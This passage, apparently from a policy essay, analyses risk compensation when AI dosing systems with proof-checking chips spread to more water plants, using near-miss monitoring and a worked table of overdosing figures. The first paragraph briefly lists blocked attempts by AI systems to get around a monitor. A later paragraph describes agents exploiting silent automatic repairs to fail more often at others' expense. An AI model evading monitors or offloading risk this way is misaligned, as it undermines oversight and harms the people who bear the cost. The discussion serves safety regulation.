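Monitoring can include counts of use and, if people report them, near misses. For the chlorine program, near misses would include a level of 3.9 milligrams per litre, a sensor error larger than the proof assumed, and an emergency handover to the backup. For AI systems in general, they would include blocked attempts to get around a monitor and flaws in the checker that researchers found before attackers did. Rejected proofs are less informative, because many would come from safe programs whose developers had not finished the proof.

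The last part of the formula is mostly judgement, and risk compensation can change it without changing the number of near misses recorded. If the water company sends its night engineer home, it may record no more near misses than before, but more of them will end in a poisoning. The regulator should therefore record, for each near miss, who was available to intervene and how much time they would have had.

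Automatic repairs can hide near misses. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) discusses software that undoes an AI agent's completed steps when a later one fails. Because the repair happens quietly, the agent can guess and fail more often, while someone else bears the added risk and the cost of the wasted computing. The paper notes that aviation safety programmes record near misses even though nobody was hurt, and proposes that each repair should lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it. That could work for software with automatic logs, but the same penalty would encourage people to conceal near misses. A regulator should therefore punish concealment and protect people who report promptly.

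### A worked assessment

Suppose that 500 plants use AI dosing and have 100 harmful overdosings a year between them. A regulator expects proof-checking chips to prevent 60 per cent of these, because the rest have causes outside the proof, such as broken pumps. After the mandate takes effect, use rises by 80 per cent, to 900 plants. The outcome depends on whether the chips are as effective as the regulator expected:

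| | Expected if use had not changed | Chips prevent 60 per cent | Chips prevent only 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 500 | 900 | 900 |
| Overdosings per plant per year | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Total overdosings per year | 40 | 72 | 108 |
| Change from the original 100 | Down 60 per cent | Down 28 per cent | Up 8 per cent |
| Share of the expected gain lost | None | 53 per cent | 113 per cent |

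The last column shows 68 more overdosings than the regulator expected. Of these, 20 occur at the original 500 plants because of the weaker chip, and the other 48 occur at the 400 new plants.

One year of good records would usually distinguish 72 from 108. If the regulator asked only whether the count was above or below 90, it would reach the wrong conclusion by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. But if there were two fatal poisonings a year before the mandate, the expected number afterwards would be 1.4 or 2.2, and telling the two cases apart with reasonable confidence would take about 20 years of records. Until then, the regulator would have to rely on overdosings, sensor errors and other near misses.

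It should also look at the original plants separately. Suppose they have the expected 40 overdosings, while the 400 new plants have 68. The total is again 108, but the chips are working as well as expected at the original plants. The problem is that AI dosing has spread to more dangerous places, perhaps with older pumps or fewer engineers. If the rate is 0.12 at both old and new plants, the chip or its world model is the more likely cause. Engineers could check by measuring the real sensor errors and repeating the same tests on covered and uncovered systems.

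If the chips prevent 60 per cent of the harm at each plant, the regulator should keep the mandate and decide whether the benefits of the new plants justify the lost safety. Total harm would return to its old level at 1,250 plants, so a review at about 1,000 would leave time to act. The regulator should also check whether serious accidents have fallen along with minor ones.

If the chips prevent only 40 per cent of overdosings, the regulator should stop further expansion at once, correct its published estimate and look for the false assumption behind it. Returning to 100 overdosings a year would mean cutting use to about 830 plants, and the regulator should close the most dangerous ones first. Removing the chips would be a mistake, because 900 plants without them would have 180 overdosings a year. If only the new plants have the problem, the regulator can require a stricter specification for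 them and leave the original plants alone.

The comparison group could change the verdict on the mandate. If use also grew by 50 per cent in similar places without the mandate, the original 500 plants would probably have become 750 anyway, with 150 overdosings a year. Even 108 overdosings a year would then be 28 per cent fewer than without the mandate. The regulator should still halt the expansion while it finds out why the chips are weaker than expected, because developers are making plans based on a wrong figure.
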